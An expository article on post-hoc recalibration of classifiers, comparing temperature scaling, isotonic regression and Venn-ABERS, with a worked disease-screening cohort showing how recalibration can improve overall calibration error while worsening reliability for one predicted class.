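# Post-hoc recalibration by temperature scaling, isotonic regression and Venn-ABERS, and its effect on reliability within classes

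## Calibration and the meanings of reliability within a class

A probabilistic classifier assigns each case a probability for each of several classes. Calibration is the agreement between those probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, it rains on about 70% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain. Checking calibration takes many forecasts, because any single day is either wet or dry. Meteorologists were doing this decades before machine learning existed. *Classifier calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2023) reprints a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts into bands ten percentage points wide. Rain followed eight of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49%, so those forecasts were slightly too low.

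Neural networks are often overconfident after training, meaning that they are right less often than their probabilities imply. Large models trained in a single pass over a very large dataset tend to be better calibrated, but Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that fine-tuning such a model for a particular task can bring the problem back. The usual remedy is a post-hoc calibrator, a function fitted on labelled cases held out from training that converts the model's output into new probabilities without changing the model. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by one fitted number. Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing step function to the outcomes. Venn-ABERS predictors run two isotonic fits for every new case and return a pair of probabilities.

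Temperature scaling, isotonic regression and Venn-ABERS usually bring predicted probabilities closer to observed frequencies over the whole population, but several studies report that the match gets worse within individual classes. This finding is hard to assess because "within a class" has at least three meanings in the literature. The same model can be reliable under one meaning and unreliable under another, and authors sometimes use the same name for different meanings.

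### From raw scores to a stated probability

A neural classifier with $K$ classes ends in $K$ raw numbers, the logits, one for each class. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes, "positive" and "negative", there is only one difference, $z$, the positive logit minus the negative logit. The probability of the positive class is $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which is 0.5 when $z = 0$, 0.881 when $z = 2$, and 0.119 when $z = -2$.

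The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, and the confidence is that probability. For example, a patient with logit −2 has a 0.119 probability of disease, so the model predicts "healthy" with confidence 0.881. With $K$ classes, confidence is at least $1/K$.

### Training, calibration and test data

Developers split their labelled cases into three sets. They fit the model's weights on the training set and the post-hoc calibrator on the calibration set, then measure the result on a test set used in neither fit. The calibration set has to be separate because a large network can memorise its training cases. It then gets nearly all of them right at very high confidence, so a calibrator fitted on those cases would have almost nothing to correct.

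In *A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning*, Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025) trained networks to detect an irregular heartbeat from the pulse signal of a wrist-worn sensor. They split the recordings in a typical way, with 70% for training and 10% each for monitoring the training, fitting the calibrators and testing. They kept each patient's recordings in a single part, since recordings from one person resemble each other. Silva Filho and colleagues describe a way to use the same labelled cases for both training and calibration when such cases are scarce. The developer cuts the data into three folds, trains on two and fits the calibrator on the third, repeats this until each fold has been used for calibration, and averages the predictions of the three resulting pairs of model and calibrator.

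### A worked cohort

In an invented example, a two-class model screens 1,000 patients for a disease. It gives 800 of them a logit of −2 and the other 200 a logit of +2, so its confidence in the predicted class is 0.881 for every patient.

| | Truly negative | Truly positive | Total | Predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted negative (logit −2) | 760 | 40 | 800 | 95% |
| Predicted positive (logit +2) | 50 | 150 | 200 | 75% |
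| Total | 810 | 190 | 1,000 | 91% |

The counts represent exact frequencies in a large population, so a calibration set and a test set from that population would have the same proportions, apart from sampling noise in real data.

### Confidence calibration and the expected calibration error

Write $Y$ for the true class, $\hat Y$ for the predicted class and $C$ for the confidence. A classifier has confidence calibration if, for every value $c$,

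$$P(Y = \hat Y \mid C = c) = c.$$

Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, gives the example of a classifier that assigns confidence 0.7 to each of ten cases and gets seven right, which makes it perfectly calibrated on those ten. This condition pools all classes, so a correct "healthy" prediction counts the same as a correct "diseased" one.

In practice a network hardly ever gives two cases exactly the same confidence, so analysts sort cases into bins of similar confidence and compare, bin by bin, the mean confidence with the share of correct predictions. A plot of one against the other is a reliability diagram, and a perfectly calibrated classifier lies on its diagonal. The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number:

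$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here $M$ is the number of bins, $n_m$ the number of cases in bin $m$, $N$ the total number of cases, and $\mathrm{acc}_m$ and $\mathrm{conf}_m$ are the accuracy and mean confidence in bin $m$. In the example cohort, every patient falls into one bin, with accuracy 0.910 and confidence 0.881, so the ECE is 0.029. By this measure the model is fairly well calibrated, though slightly underconfident.

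The ECE depends on the number of bins and on whether they have equal width or hold equal numbers of cases. In a finite sample, it is usually above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model. A model can also score well without distinguishing ill patients from healthy ones. Suppose it ignored its input and gave all 1,000 patients a probability of disease of 0.19, the share who are really ill. It would predict "healthy" every time with confidence 0.81 and be right 81% of the time, so its ECE would be exactly zero.

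### Proper scores and what they contain

A proper scoring rule closes that loophole. It gives each forecast a penalty, and the expected penalty is lowest when the forecaster states the true probabilities. If the lowest value occurs only there, the rule is strictly proper. The two rules in general use are the log loss and the Brier score. With $y_k = 1$ for the true class and 0 for the others, they are

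$$\text{log loss} = -\sum_{k} y_k \ln p_k, \qquad \text{Brier score} = \sum_{k} (y_k - p_k)^2 .$$

The log loss depends only on the probability assigned to the true class. It penalizes confident errors heavily and is infinite when that probability is zero, whereas the Brier score never exceeds 2. For two classes, many authors halve the Brier score, which leaves $(y-p)^2$ for the positive class alone. The figures for the cohort below use this halved score.

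It takes one line of algebra to see why the Brier score rewards honesty. If an event happens with probability $q$ and the forecaster states $p$, the expected halved score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The first term is the squared distance between the forecast and the true probability, and it is zero only when $p = q$. The second term does not depend on the forecast. For the log loss, the same calculation gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, plus the entropy of the outcome.

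Averaging this over all the cases a classifier meets gives a decomposition that meteorologists worked out in the 1960s and 1970s. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, writes it as

$$\bar S = \mathrm{MCB} - \mathrm{DSC} + \mathrm{UNC}.$$

Uncertainty (UNC) is the score of a constant forecast of the overall class frequencies, which are 0.19 and 0.81 in the cohort. It measures how hard the problem is, independently of any model. Miscalibration (MCB) is how much the mean score would fall if each of the model's outputs were replaced by the class frequencies observed among the cases with that output. Discrimination (DSC) is how much better those corrected outputs score than the constant forecast, so it measures how well the model separates the classes, regardless of the numerical values of its original outputs.

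In the cohort, the model predicts 0.119 where the disease frequency is 0.05, and 0.881 where it is 0.75. The miscalibration component of the Brier score is $0.8\times 0.069^2 + 0.2\times 0.131^2 = 0.0073$, the uncertainty is $0.19\times 0.81 = 0.1539$, and the discrimination is $0.8\times(0.05-0.19)^2 + 0.2\times(0.75-0.19)^2 = 0.0784$.

| Uncalibrated cohort | Mean score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
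|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (halved) | 0.0828 | 0.0073 | 0.0784 | 0.1539 |
| Log loss | 0.3069 | 0.0356 | 0.2149 | 0.4862 |

Berta and colleagues add an interpretation that is handy for judging calibrators. Write $f$ for the model and $g$ for any function applied to its output. The miscalibration term then equals the mean score of $f$ minus the lowest mean score that any $g$ can reach:

$$\mathrm{MCB}(f) = \mathrm{Risk}(f) - \min_{g}\,\mathrm{Risk}(g\circ f)$$

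A perfect post-hoc calibrator could remove all of this term and nothing else. For the cohort, the best possible function of the output maps 0.119 to 0.05 and 0.881 to 0.75, which lowers the Brier score from 0.0828 to 0.0755 and the log loss from 0.307 to 0.271.

A poor calibrator can also make predictions worse by merging outputs that the model had rightly kept apart. Resin found an example among seven image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The calibrator was histogram binning, which replaces each probability with the observed frequency in its bin. It was applied to each class separately, with no step to make the results add up to one. With all three scores multiplied by 100, the miscalibration term fell from 0.063 to 0.009, but discrimination also fell, from 8.28 to 7.18, and the Brier score more than doubled, from 0.78 to 1.83. The share of wrong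 predictions rose from 4.9% to 11%. A study that reported only calibration error would have recorded this as an improvement, which is a good reason to distrust claims about a calibrator that don't include a proper score.

### Three ways to ask about a class

The cohort's ECE of 0.029 hides a good deal. A patient who gets a result does not receive a bare confidence. The patient hears "you probably have the disease" or "you probably do not", and wants to know how far to trust that particular message. Predicted-class reliability is the condition that answers this. For every class $k$ and every confidence $c$,

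$$P(Y = k \mid \hat Y = k,\; C = c) = c.$$

The 800 patients with a negative prediction and the 200 with a positive prediction all get a confidence of 0.881. The negative predictions are right for 95% of patients, so their confidence is 0.069 too low, while the positive predictions are right for 75%, so their confidence is 0.131 too high. Both gaps are much larger than the overall gap of 0.029, where the errors partly cancel because they have opposite signs: $0.8\times 0.069 - 0.2\times 0.131 = 0.029$. Adding the two terms instead of subtracting them gives a predicted-class ECE of 0.082.

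The difference can change a decision. Suppose a needless treatment does four times as much harm as a missed case. The standard rule is then to treat only when the probability of disease exceeds $4/(4+1) = 0.8$. All 200 positive patients have a stated probability of 0.881, so they would be treated under this rule. But their real probability is 0.75, which is below the threshold. Treating them all does $50\times 4 = 200$ units of harm, compared with 150 for treating none.

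Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, gave an extreme example of the same cancellation. Two kinds of patient are equally common. The model predicts disease 1 for the first kind and disease 2 for the second, each time with confidence 0.6. The first prediction is right 20% of the time and the second is always right. Average accuracy is 0.6, so confidence calibration is perfect and the ECE is zero, although 0.6 is badly wrong for both kinds of patient. The predicted-class ECE, which measures calibration separately for each predicted class, is 0.4. They found a milder form of this in a real network on CIFAR-10. Among its predictions with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, overall accuracy nearly matched the mean confidence of 0.545, but accuracy was about 0.2 for one predicted class and about 0.9 for another. They also proved that the exact predicted-class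 ECE is never smaller than the exact ordinary ECE.

One-against-the-rest calibration starts from the probability of a fixed class, whether or not the model ends up predicting it. With $p_k(X)$ for the probability that the model gives class $k$ on input $X$, the condition is that for every $k$ and every value $q$,

$$P(Y = k \mid p_k(X) = q) = q.$$

This matters when low probabilities affect decisions, for example when a doctor will order a scan at a 10% chance of cancer. In the cohort, 5% of the patients given a 0.119 probability of disease have it, as do 75% of those given 0.881. The gaps are again 0.069 and 0.131, as they must be with two classes. The same condition also implies a weaker one, that the average predicted probability of a class should equal its overall frequency. The model fails this too, with an average prediction of 0.272 for a disease whose frequency is 0.190.

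True-class reliability sorts the patients by what they really have and compares confidence with accuracy inside each of those groups:

$$P(\hat Y = k \mid Y = k,\; C = c) = c.$$

The model classifies 760 of the 810 healthy patients correctly, an accuracy of 0.938 against a confidence of 0.881, which leaves a gap of 0.057. It classifies 150 of the 190 ill patients correctly, an accuracy of 0.789, and the gap is 0.091. Doctors call these accuracies specificity and sensitivity, whereas the 95% and 75% in the predicted-class comparison are the negative and positive predictive values. All four numbers come from the same table of counts but measure different things. For example, sensitivity is the share of ill people the test catches, not the probability that someone with a positive result is ill.

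| Uncalibrated gap between confidence and accuracy | Negative class | Positive class |
|---|---|---|
| By predicted class | 0.069 (too cautious) | 0.131 (overconfident) |
| By true class | 0.057 (too cautious) | 0.091 (overconfident) |

### Which kind of reliability implies which

Above all the notions that look at one number at a time stands full calibration. It asks that among all cases with the same complete list of probabilities, the classes occur in exactly those proportions:

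$$P(Y = k \mid p(X) = (p_1,\dots,p_K)) = p_k \quad\text{for every } k.$$

With many classes, nobody can check whether the whole list of predicted probabilities is calibrated, because almost no two cases share the same list. Gupta and Ramdas put the practical limit at four or five classes. Weaker notions of calibration exist because they can be measured. Checking confidence calibration takes a single reliability diagram, and checking predicted-class or one-against-the-rest calibration takes one for each class.

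*Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) shows that, with three or more classes, full calibration implies both predicted-class reliability and one-against-the-rest calibration, and predicted-class reliability implies confidence calibration. No other implications hold among these notions. In one of the paper's examples, a three-class model always assigns probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, while the true frequencies are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. It always predicts class 1 with confidence 0.4 and is right 40% of the time, so its predicted-class reliability is perfect, but its probabilities for the other two classes are wrong.

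A model can also have perfect one-against-the-rest calibration and still fail confidence calibration. Silva Filho and colleagues construct 40 cases on which a three-class model does this, with an accuracy of 0.35 on the 20 cases where its confidence is 0.4. This happens because the two checks pool different cases. The one-against-the-rest check for class 1 includes every case where that class has a probability of 0.4, even those where another class has 0.6 and is therefore predicted.

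With two classes, most of these distinctions disappear. The probability of the positive class determines that of the negative class, so one-against-the-rest calibration is equivalent to full calibration. The predicted class and the confidence together also determine the probability, so predicted-class reliability is the same condition. This is why the values 0.069 and 0.131 appeared twice for the cohort.

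For binary problems, one-against-the-rest and full calibration are equivalent, but Resin and colleagues show that confidence calibration is strictly weaker. Silva Filho and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that all three are equivalent. The example by Gupta and Ramdas with two kinds of patient is a counterexample, since it doesn't require a third disease. The error matters because the literature on medical tests contains many two-class problems, where a reader who trusts the equivalence would take a low ECE as proof that positive and negative results are both reliable.

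True-class reliability is outside this hierarchy, because even full calibration does not imply it. For example, the constant forecast of 0.19 for every patient is fully calibrated and therefore has perfect predicted-class reliability. It classifies every patient as healthy with confidence 0.81. This is right for all 810 healthy patients, a gap of 0.19 between accuracy and confidence, and wrong for all 190 ill patients, a gap of 0.81. Grouping patients by true class uses the outcome, which is unknown at the time of the forecast, so a poor true-class figure does not by itself show that the probabilities are wrong.

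### Local reliability

Every condition so far, except the true-class one, groups cases by what the model outputs. Two patients with quite different histories can get the same output, and errors on them can cancel just as errors on positive and negative predictions do. Local reliability asks for agreement among cases that are similar in themselves:

$$P(Y = k \mid X \text{ close to } x) \approx p_k(x) \quad\text{for every case } x \text{ and class } k.$$

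"Close" needs a definition. Barbera, Perini and colleagues (2026), in *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance*, supply one. They give every other case $j$ a weight $w_{ij}$ that shrinks with its distance from case $i$, take the weighted class frequencies among those neighbours, and require the model's probabilities to stay within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of them:

$$\left\| \, p(x_i) - \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\, y_j}{\sum_j w_{ij}} \, \right\|_1 \le \varepsilon$$

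Here $y_j$ is a list with a one for the true class of case $j$ and zeros elsewhere, and the double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences over the classes. As the amount of data grows, and under some regularity conditions, a model that meets this requirement is also within about $\varepsilon$ of full calibration, but the reverse does not hold.

Local assessments of calibration depend on the size of the neighbourhood. A wide neighbourhood moves the result towards the population average, and a narrow one holds too few cases to estimate a frequency. Rare regions of the data, where local errors are most likely, have few neighbours to count. Doctors would most like the limiting case, a probability that is right for one particular patient, but Bench and colleagues note that robust measures for it are lacking.

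### One word, several meanings

Published work uses the names for these kinds of calibration inconsistently. Gupta and Ramdas coined "top-label calibration" for predicted-class reliability, to distinguish it from confidence calibration. Lane, however, uses the term for confidence calibration, and *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) calls classifiers "top-label confidence calibrated" in the same sense. Some authors use "marginal" for one-against-the-rest calibration, while others use it only for agreement between the average predicted probability and the overall class frequency.

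| Notion | Cases that it pools | Other names in use |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence calibration | Same confidence | Top-label, perfect or global calibration |
| Predicted-class reliability | Same predicted class and confidence | Top-label calibration, class-wise confidence calibration |
| One-against-the-rest calibration | Same probability for one given class | Class-wise or marginal calibration |
| Full calibration | Same complete list of probabilities | Canonical, strong, joint, multiclass or auto-calibration |
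| True-class reliability | Same true class and confidence | Adaptivity, per-class or class-conditional calibration |
| Local reliability | Similar inputs | Local calibration |

The term "local" causes the most confusion in studies of post-hoc calibrators. Bench and colleagues call an error "local" or "small-scale" when they compute it over bins of the model's own score, and use "adaptivity" when they first split the cases by something else, such as true class in their heartbeat experiment. Their list of metrics accordingly labels the ordinary ECE local, but they also present the ECE of the whole test set under the heading of global evaluation and once call the per-class results "conditional/local". Barbera and colleagues use "global" for every notion that depends only on predicted probabilities, including the ordinary ECE. A claim that recalibration improved global reliability and harmed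 local reliability is therefore ambiguous unless the reader knows how the cases were grouped. The per-class losses in the heartbeat experiment are losses of true-class reliability.

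## Temperature scaling: one number fitted to all classes

Temperature scaling is the simplest of the three calibrators and the most popular for neural networks. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) made it the standard method. It fits a single number, the temperature $T$, and applies it to every case and class. The method can therefore only raise or lower confidence for all classes together. If a model is too cautious about one class and overconfident about the other, any correction that helps the first hurts the second.

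### The method step by step

The developer runs the trained network on the calibration set and keeps, for each case $i$, the logits $z_{i1},\dots,z_{iK}$ and the true class $y_i$. Any temperature $T>0$ gives a new set of probabilities:

$$q_{ik} = \frac{e^{z_{ik}/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_{ij}/T}}$$

The developer then chooses the $T$ with the lowest log loss over the $n$ calibration cases,

$$\hat T = \arg\min_{T>0}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln q_{i y_i},$$

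and from then on divides the logits of every new case by $\hat T$ before applying the softmax. Since the search covers only one number, it takes a fraction of a second.

A temperature above 1 shrinks the differences between logits and pulls the probabilities towards $1/K$, while a temperature below 1 widens them and pushes the top probability towards 1. With logits 3, 1 and 0, the top probability is 0.84 at $T=1$, 0.63 at $T=2$ and 0.98 at $T=0.5$.

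Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class, because dividing all the logits of a case by the same positive number keeps them in the same order. Accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and the two predictive values therefore stay the same. In the cohort, the counts of 760, 40, 50 and 150 are identical before and after scaling, and only the confidence of the predictions changes.

With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change the order of cases by confidence. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, point out that dividing the logits by $T$ is the same as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to add up to one, so the method also works for a model that outputs only probabilities. For example, a case with probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 has higher confidence than one with 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. At $T=0.5$, their top probabilities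 become 0.51 and 0.63, so the order reverses. A hospital that sends its least confident predictions to a specialist could therefore send different patients after scaling.

### The condition that the best temperature satisfies

The algebra is easier with $\beta = 1/T$. The log loss of case $i$ is then

$$-\beta z_{i y_i} + \ln \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\beta z_{ij}}.$$

The derivative of the first term with respect to $\beta$ is $-z_{iy_i}$. The derivative of the second is the average of the case's logits weighted by the scaled probabilities, $\bar z_i = \sum_k q_{ik} z_{ik}$. At the lowest log loss these derivatives add up to zero over the calibration set, which gives

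$$\sum_i z_{i y_i} = \sum_i \bar z_i .$$

The left side is the sum of the logits that the model gave to the true classes. The right side is the sum we would expect if the true classes occurred with exactly the scaled probabilities. If the left side is larger at $T=1$, the model is underconfident and the best temperature is below 1. If it is smaller, the model is overconfident and the best temperature is above 1.

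Mattei and Loureiro show that the second derivative of the log loss is the average variance of the logits under the scaled probabilities. A variance is never negative, so the loss curve is bowl-shaped and any simple search finds the minimum if there is one. A minimum exists if the model makes at least one error on the calibration set and does better than guessing. If the model doesn't beat guessing, the log loss keeps falling as $T$ grows. If it makes no errors, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, and the fitted model would assign probability 1 to every prediction. This can easily happen with a very accurate model and a small calibration set. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 as one remedy, but this would also prevent the method from correcting an underconfident model, such as the one in the cohort.

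The condition also means that, at the best temperature, the observed log loss equals the average entropy of the scaled predictions, which is the log loss they would have if their probabilities were correct. In the uncalibrated cohort, the average entropy is 0.365 and the observed log loss is lower, at 0.307, because the model is right more often than its probabilities imply.

The true classes of the calibration cases affect the fit only through the total on the left side of the equation, so two calibration sets with the same logits and the same total get the same temperature, even if the errors fall in entirely different classes. Guo and colleagues proved that, among all ways of assigning probabilities to the calibration cases that satisfy the equation, temperature scaling has the highest entropy.

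### Fitting the cohort

A patient in the cohort has a difference of 2 between the two logits, so the predicted class can have logit 2 and the other class logit 0. The model is right for 910 patients, and the left side of the equation is $910 \times 2 = 1{,}820$. If $q$ is the new confidence, the right side is $1{,}000 \times 2q$. Hence $q = 0.91$, and the temperature follows from

$$\frac{2}{T} = \ln\frac{0.91}{0.09} = 2.314, \qquad T \approx 0.86.$$

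Splitting the two totals by predicted class shows how the equation balances:

| Prediction | Total of true-class logits | Total expected at $T\approx 0.86$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative (800 patients) | 1,520 | 1,456 | +64 |
| Positive (200 patients) | 300 | 364 | −64 |
| All | 1,820 | 1,820 | 0 |

The negative predictions are right more often than their new confidence implies, and the positive predictions less often. These two gaps have the same size and opposite signs, so the condition holds exactly. It would also hold at the same temperature if all 90 wrong predictions were positive.

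| | Uncalibrated | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of every prediction | 0.881 | 0.910 |
| ECE | 0.029 | 0 |
| Gap for negative predictions (too cautious) | 0.069 | 0.040 |
| Gap for positive predictions (overconfident) | 0.131 | 0.160 |
| Predicted-class ECE | 0.082 | 0.064 |
| Log loss | 0.3069 | 0.3025 |
| Brier score (halved) | 0.0828 | 0.0819 |

Every score that averages over patients improves, including the predicted-class ECE, because confidence moves 0.029 closer to the truth for 800 patients and 0.029 further from it for 200. An average that weights the two classes equally stays at 0.100, and the loss is visible only in the separate figure for positive predictions.

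This loss can change a decision. Suppose that, in the earlier treatment rule, a needless treatment does nine times as much harm as a missed case, which puts the threshold at 0.9. Before scaling, the 200 patients with a positive prediction fall below the threshold and go untreated, which causes 150 units of harm. After scaling, their stated probability is 0.91, so all of them are treated and the harm is $50 \times 9 = 450$ units. Scaling triples the harm here even though it reduces the ECE to zero.

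Temperature scaling also improves log loss only slightly, closing about an eighth of the gap between the original model's log loss and 0.271, the lowest that any function of its output could reach. Dividing the logit by $T$ rescales it but cannot shift it, and this model's error is nearly all shift. Subtracting 0.92 from every patient's positive-minus-negative logit would give probabilities of disease of 0.051 and 0.746, which are almost exactly right. *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty-aware machine learning, presents vector scaling as the generalisation that allows this kind of correction, since it gives each class its own scale and offset.

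Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only calibrator linear in the logits that never changes the predicted class. Any linear method that corrects classes differently will therefore change the prediction in some possible cases.

### When the smaller class gains

Calibration worsened for positive predictions in this cohort because the model was underconfident overall. If it had started with confidence 0.97 in every prediction, with the same counts, the fitted confidence would again have been 0.91, this time with a temperature of about 1.5. The gap would have fallen from 0.22 to 0.16 for positive predictions and risen from 0.02 to 0.04 for negative predictions, the larger class. The predicted-class ECE would have risen slightly, from 0.060 to 0.064.

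When all cases have the same confidence, temperature scaling moves that confidence to the overall accuracy. For the positive predictions, which have an accuracy of 0.75, this worsens calibration if the starting confidence is between 0.59 and 0.91 and improves it if the starting confidence is outside that range. Models are usually overconfident, so scaling tends to improve calibration for a small class with below-average accuracy, although its confidence remains too high.

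The fitted temperature shows whether a network was overconfident (above 1) or too cautious (below 1). Guo and colleagues found mostly overconfident networks, and people came to expect temperatures above 1. But *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024), which covers many networks trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, found most of them too cautious. Training that shows rare classes more often than they really occur can also make a network too cautious. In *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance* (2026), three networks trained this way on images of cervical cells had average fitted temperatures of about 0.25 to 0.40, and for two of them the value was at the lower limit of the search. Temperature scaling is most likely to harm a weaker class in models like these.

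### From Cox's test to a standard method

Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the same single factor to test whether the probabilities of a two-class forecaster were calibrated. Medical researchers still use variants of the test. Guo and colleagues, who did not know of an earlier use in calibration, derived the method by simplifying Platt scaling, which fits a factor and an offset to the logit of a two-class model.

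Guo and colleagues tested 19 combinations of a network and a dataset, covering photographs, house numbers, news articles and film reviews. Temperature scaling lowered the log loss in all 19 and the ECE in 18. In the best-known result, it reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Matrix scaling, which has about 10,000 parameters for 100 classes, raised the ECE to 25.49% because it is flexible enough to fit the noise in a calibration set of 5,000 images. The main advantage of a single parameter is that it resists this kind of overfitting, as Silva Filho and colleagues also note. Histogram binning had a lower ECE than temperature scaling on photographs of cars (1.74% against 2.35%) and on house numbers (0.14% against 0.17%), so Guo and colleagues slightly overstated their results when they wrote that temperature scaling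 beat all the other methods on images.

When Guo et al. (2017) fitted vector scaling, the factors for the different classes came out nearly equal, and they inferred that the miscalibration of neural networks is "intrinsically low dimensional". If this were generally true, one temperature would be enough for every class. But their main measure was the ECE, which pools all the classes and would miss errors that cancel between classes.

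### Classes that lose on real data

In *Beyond temperature scaling*, Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019) measured calibration class by class. They used a wide residual network, a type Guo and colleagues had also tested, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Temperature scaling cut the network's ECE from 0.045 to 0.008 but only halved the calibration error measured for each class against the rest. The remaining errors were systematic, with probabilities too high for one class and too low for another.

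To check whether these were more than sampling noise, they drew 10,000 sets of artificial labels from the scaled probabilities and measured the calibration error on each set. For the ordinary ECE, 170 of the 10,000 sets had a larger error than the real labels, so the test did not reject confidence calibration at the 1% level. It did reject one-against-the-rest calibration, with a p-value below 0.0001.

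In the supplement to their paper, Kull and colleagues show a case where temperature scaling made some of the probabilities for two classes worse. The dataset has 625 cases in three classes, and the model is a simple neural network. Before calibration, its probabilities for class 1 were too low. For classes 2 and 3 they were too high between about 0.2 and 0.5 and too low above that. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE from 0.085 to 0.054 and improved the upper range for classes 2 and 3, but it increased the error for both classes between 0.2 and 0.6.

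This example is good evidence that the effect occurs but weak evidence of its size, because Kull and colleagues read the loss off reliability diagrams for a small dataset and give no separate figure for that range. The one-against-the-rest error averaged over the three classes still fell from 0.206 to 0.154, so the gains outweighed the losses even by the class-wise measure.

The result was worse in their second example, in which AdaBoost, a method that combines many weak classifiers, sorted 1,728 cars into four grades. Temperature scaling left the ECE almost unchanged (0.146 before and 0.147 after) and raised the one-against-the-rest error from 0.296 to 0.327. Calibration improved for one grade and worsened for the others. But the one-against-the-rest error fell for all 14 image networks in the same supplement. Temperature scaling seems to suit neural networks much better than other kinds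 of classifier, at least on the average over classes.

Classes can also differ in calibration because the network learned them at different times. Yun, Choi and Han (2026), in *MT-CC*, studied networks that learn new classes in batches and partly forget the old ones. After ten batches, confidence generally exceeded accuracy by more for the old classes than for the new ones, and a single temperature could not fit both. When they fitted the temperature on data from the newest classes only, the ECE of a residual network on CIFAR-100 fell from 27.6% to 16.1%. Most of the remaining error came from the unrepresentative calibration data. One temperature fitted on perturbed images designed for this setting reduced the ECE to 6.0%, and two temperatures, with a small network to choose between them for each case, reduced it to 4.5%.

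Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, prove that even the best temperature can fail where two classes overlap if the network fits its training data perfectly. The correct probability there is one half for each of the two classes, but temperature scaling moves the probabilities of all $K$ classes towards $1/K$.

### A lower log loss with a higher ECE

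Temperature scaling usually lowers the ECE as well as the log loss, but this isn't guaranteed. The exception among the 19 experiments of Guo and colleagues was a set of Reuters news articles, where the log loss fell from 0.102 to 0.0994 but the ECE rose from 0.85% to 0.91%. They suggest that the choice of bins or test data may explain this tiny rise. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* reports a larger one, from 6.27% to 8.92%, for an image network with more than 10,000 classes. Yun and colleagues also found that temperature scaling raised the ECE, from 6.2% to 6.4% and from 10.7% to 11.8%, for a transformer network that had learned its classes in batches. Their calibration data lacked the classes from earlier batches, which may explain the rise.

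One reason for the mismatch is visible in the optimality condition. With two classes, let a group of $n_g$ cases have logit difference $d_g$, accuracy $a_g$ and scaled confidence $q_g$. The condition then becomes

$$\sum_g n_g\, d_g\,(a_g - q_g) = 0.$$

Fitting the temperature by log loss weights each gap between confidence and accuracy by the logit difference, so an error among very confident predictions counts more than an equal error among less confident ones. The ECE weights both equally. Suppose 900 cases have a logit difference of 1 and are right 73.1% of the time, which matches their confidence. Another 100 cases have a logit difference of 4 and a confidence of 0.982, but only 88 of them are right. The ECE is 0.010. The temperature that minimizes the log loss is 1.22, which lowers confidence to 0.694 in the large group and 0.964 in the small one. The log loss falls from 0.574 to 0.570,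 but the ECE rises to 0.042 because the large group is no longer calibrated.

Fitting $T$ to the usual log loss has a further drawback when there are many classes. This loss lowers the confidence of a wrong prediction only indirectly, by raising the probability of the true class. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* therefore treats calibration as a two-class problem, in which the prediction is either correct or incorrect, and fits $T$ to the two-class log loss. For the network with more than 10,000 classes, this reduced the ECE from 8.92% with standard temperature scaling to 6.55%, still slightly above the uncalibrated model's 6.27%. On text data with three classes, it made almost no difference.

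Some developers fit $T$ to the ECE, an option that *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) lists alongside the log loss. This deals with the mismatch on the calibration set, but the result depends on the choice of bins. It does not correct miscalibration within individual classes. In the cohort, minimising the ECE gives the same temperature of 0.86 and leaves the same gap of 0.160 for patients with a positive prediction.

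## Isotonic regression: a rising step function fitted to outcomes

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. Among all functions that satisfy this assumption, it picks the one that best fits the outcomes in the calibration set. Because the correction has no fixed formula, it can lower the confidence of positive predictions while raising that of negative ones, which a single temperature cannot do. Ayer and colleagues published the algorithm in 1955. *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026) credits Zadrozny and Elkan with first using it to recalibrate classifiers, in 2002.

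### The fitting problem and its algorithm

Let $s_i$ be the model's score for the positive class on calibration case $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the case is positive and 0 if it is negative. The total squared error of a candidate function $f$ over the $n$ calibration cases is

$$E(f) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(y_i - f(s_i)\bigr)^2 ,$$

and the isotonic fit, written $\hat f$, is the non-decreasing function that makes this total smallest.

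Isotonic regression uses only the order of the scores, so logits and probabilities give the same fitted values. The developer has nothing to tune. With more than two classes, the usual approach is to fit one step function per class and rescale the results to add up to one.

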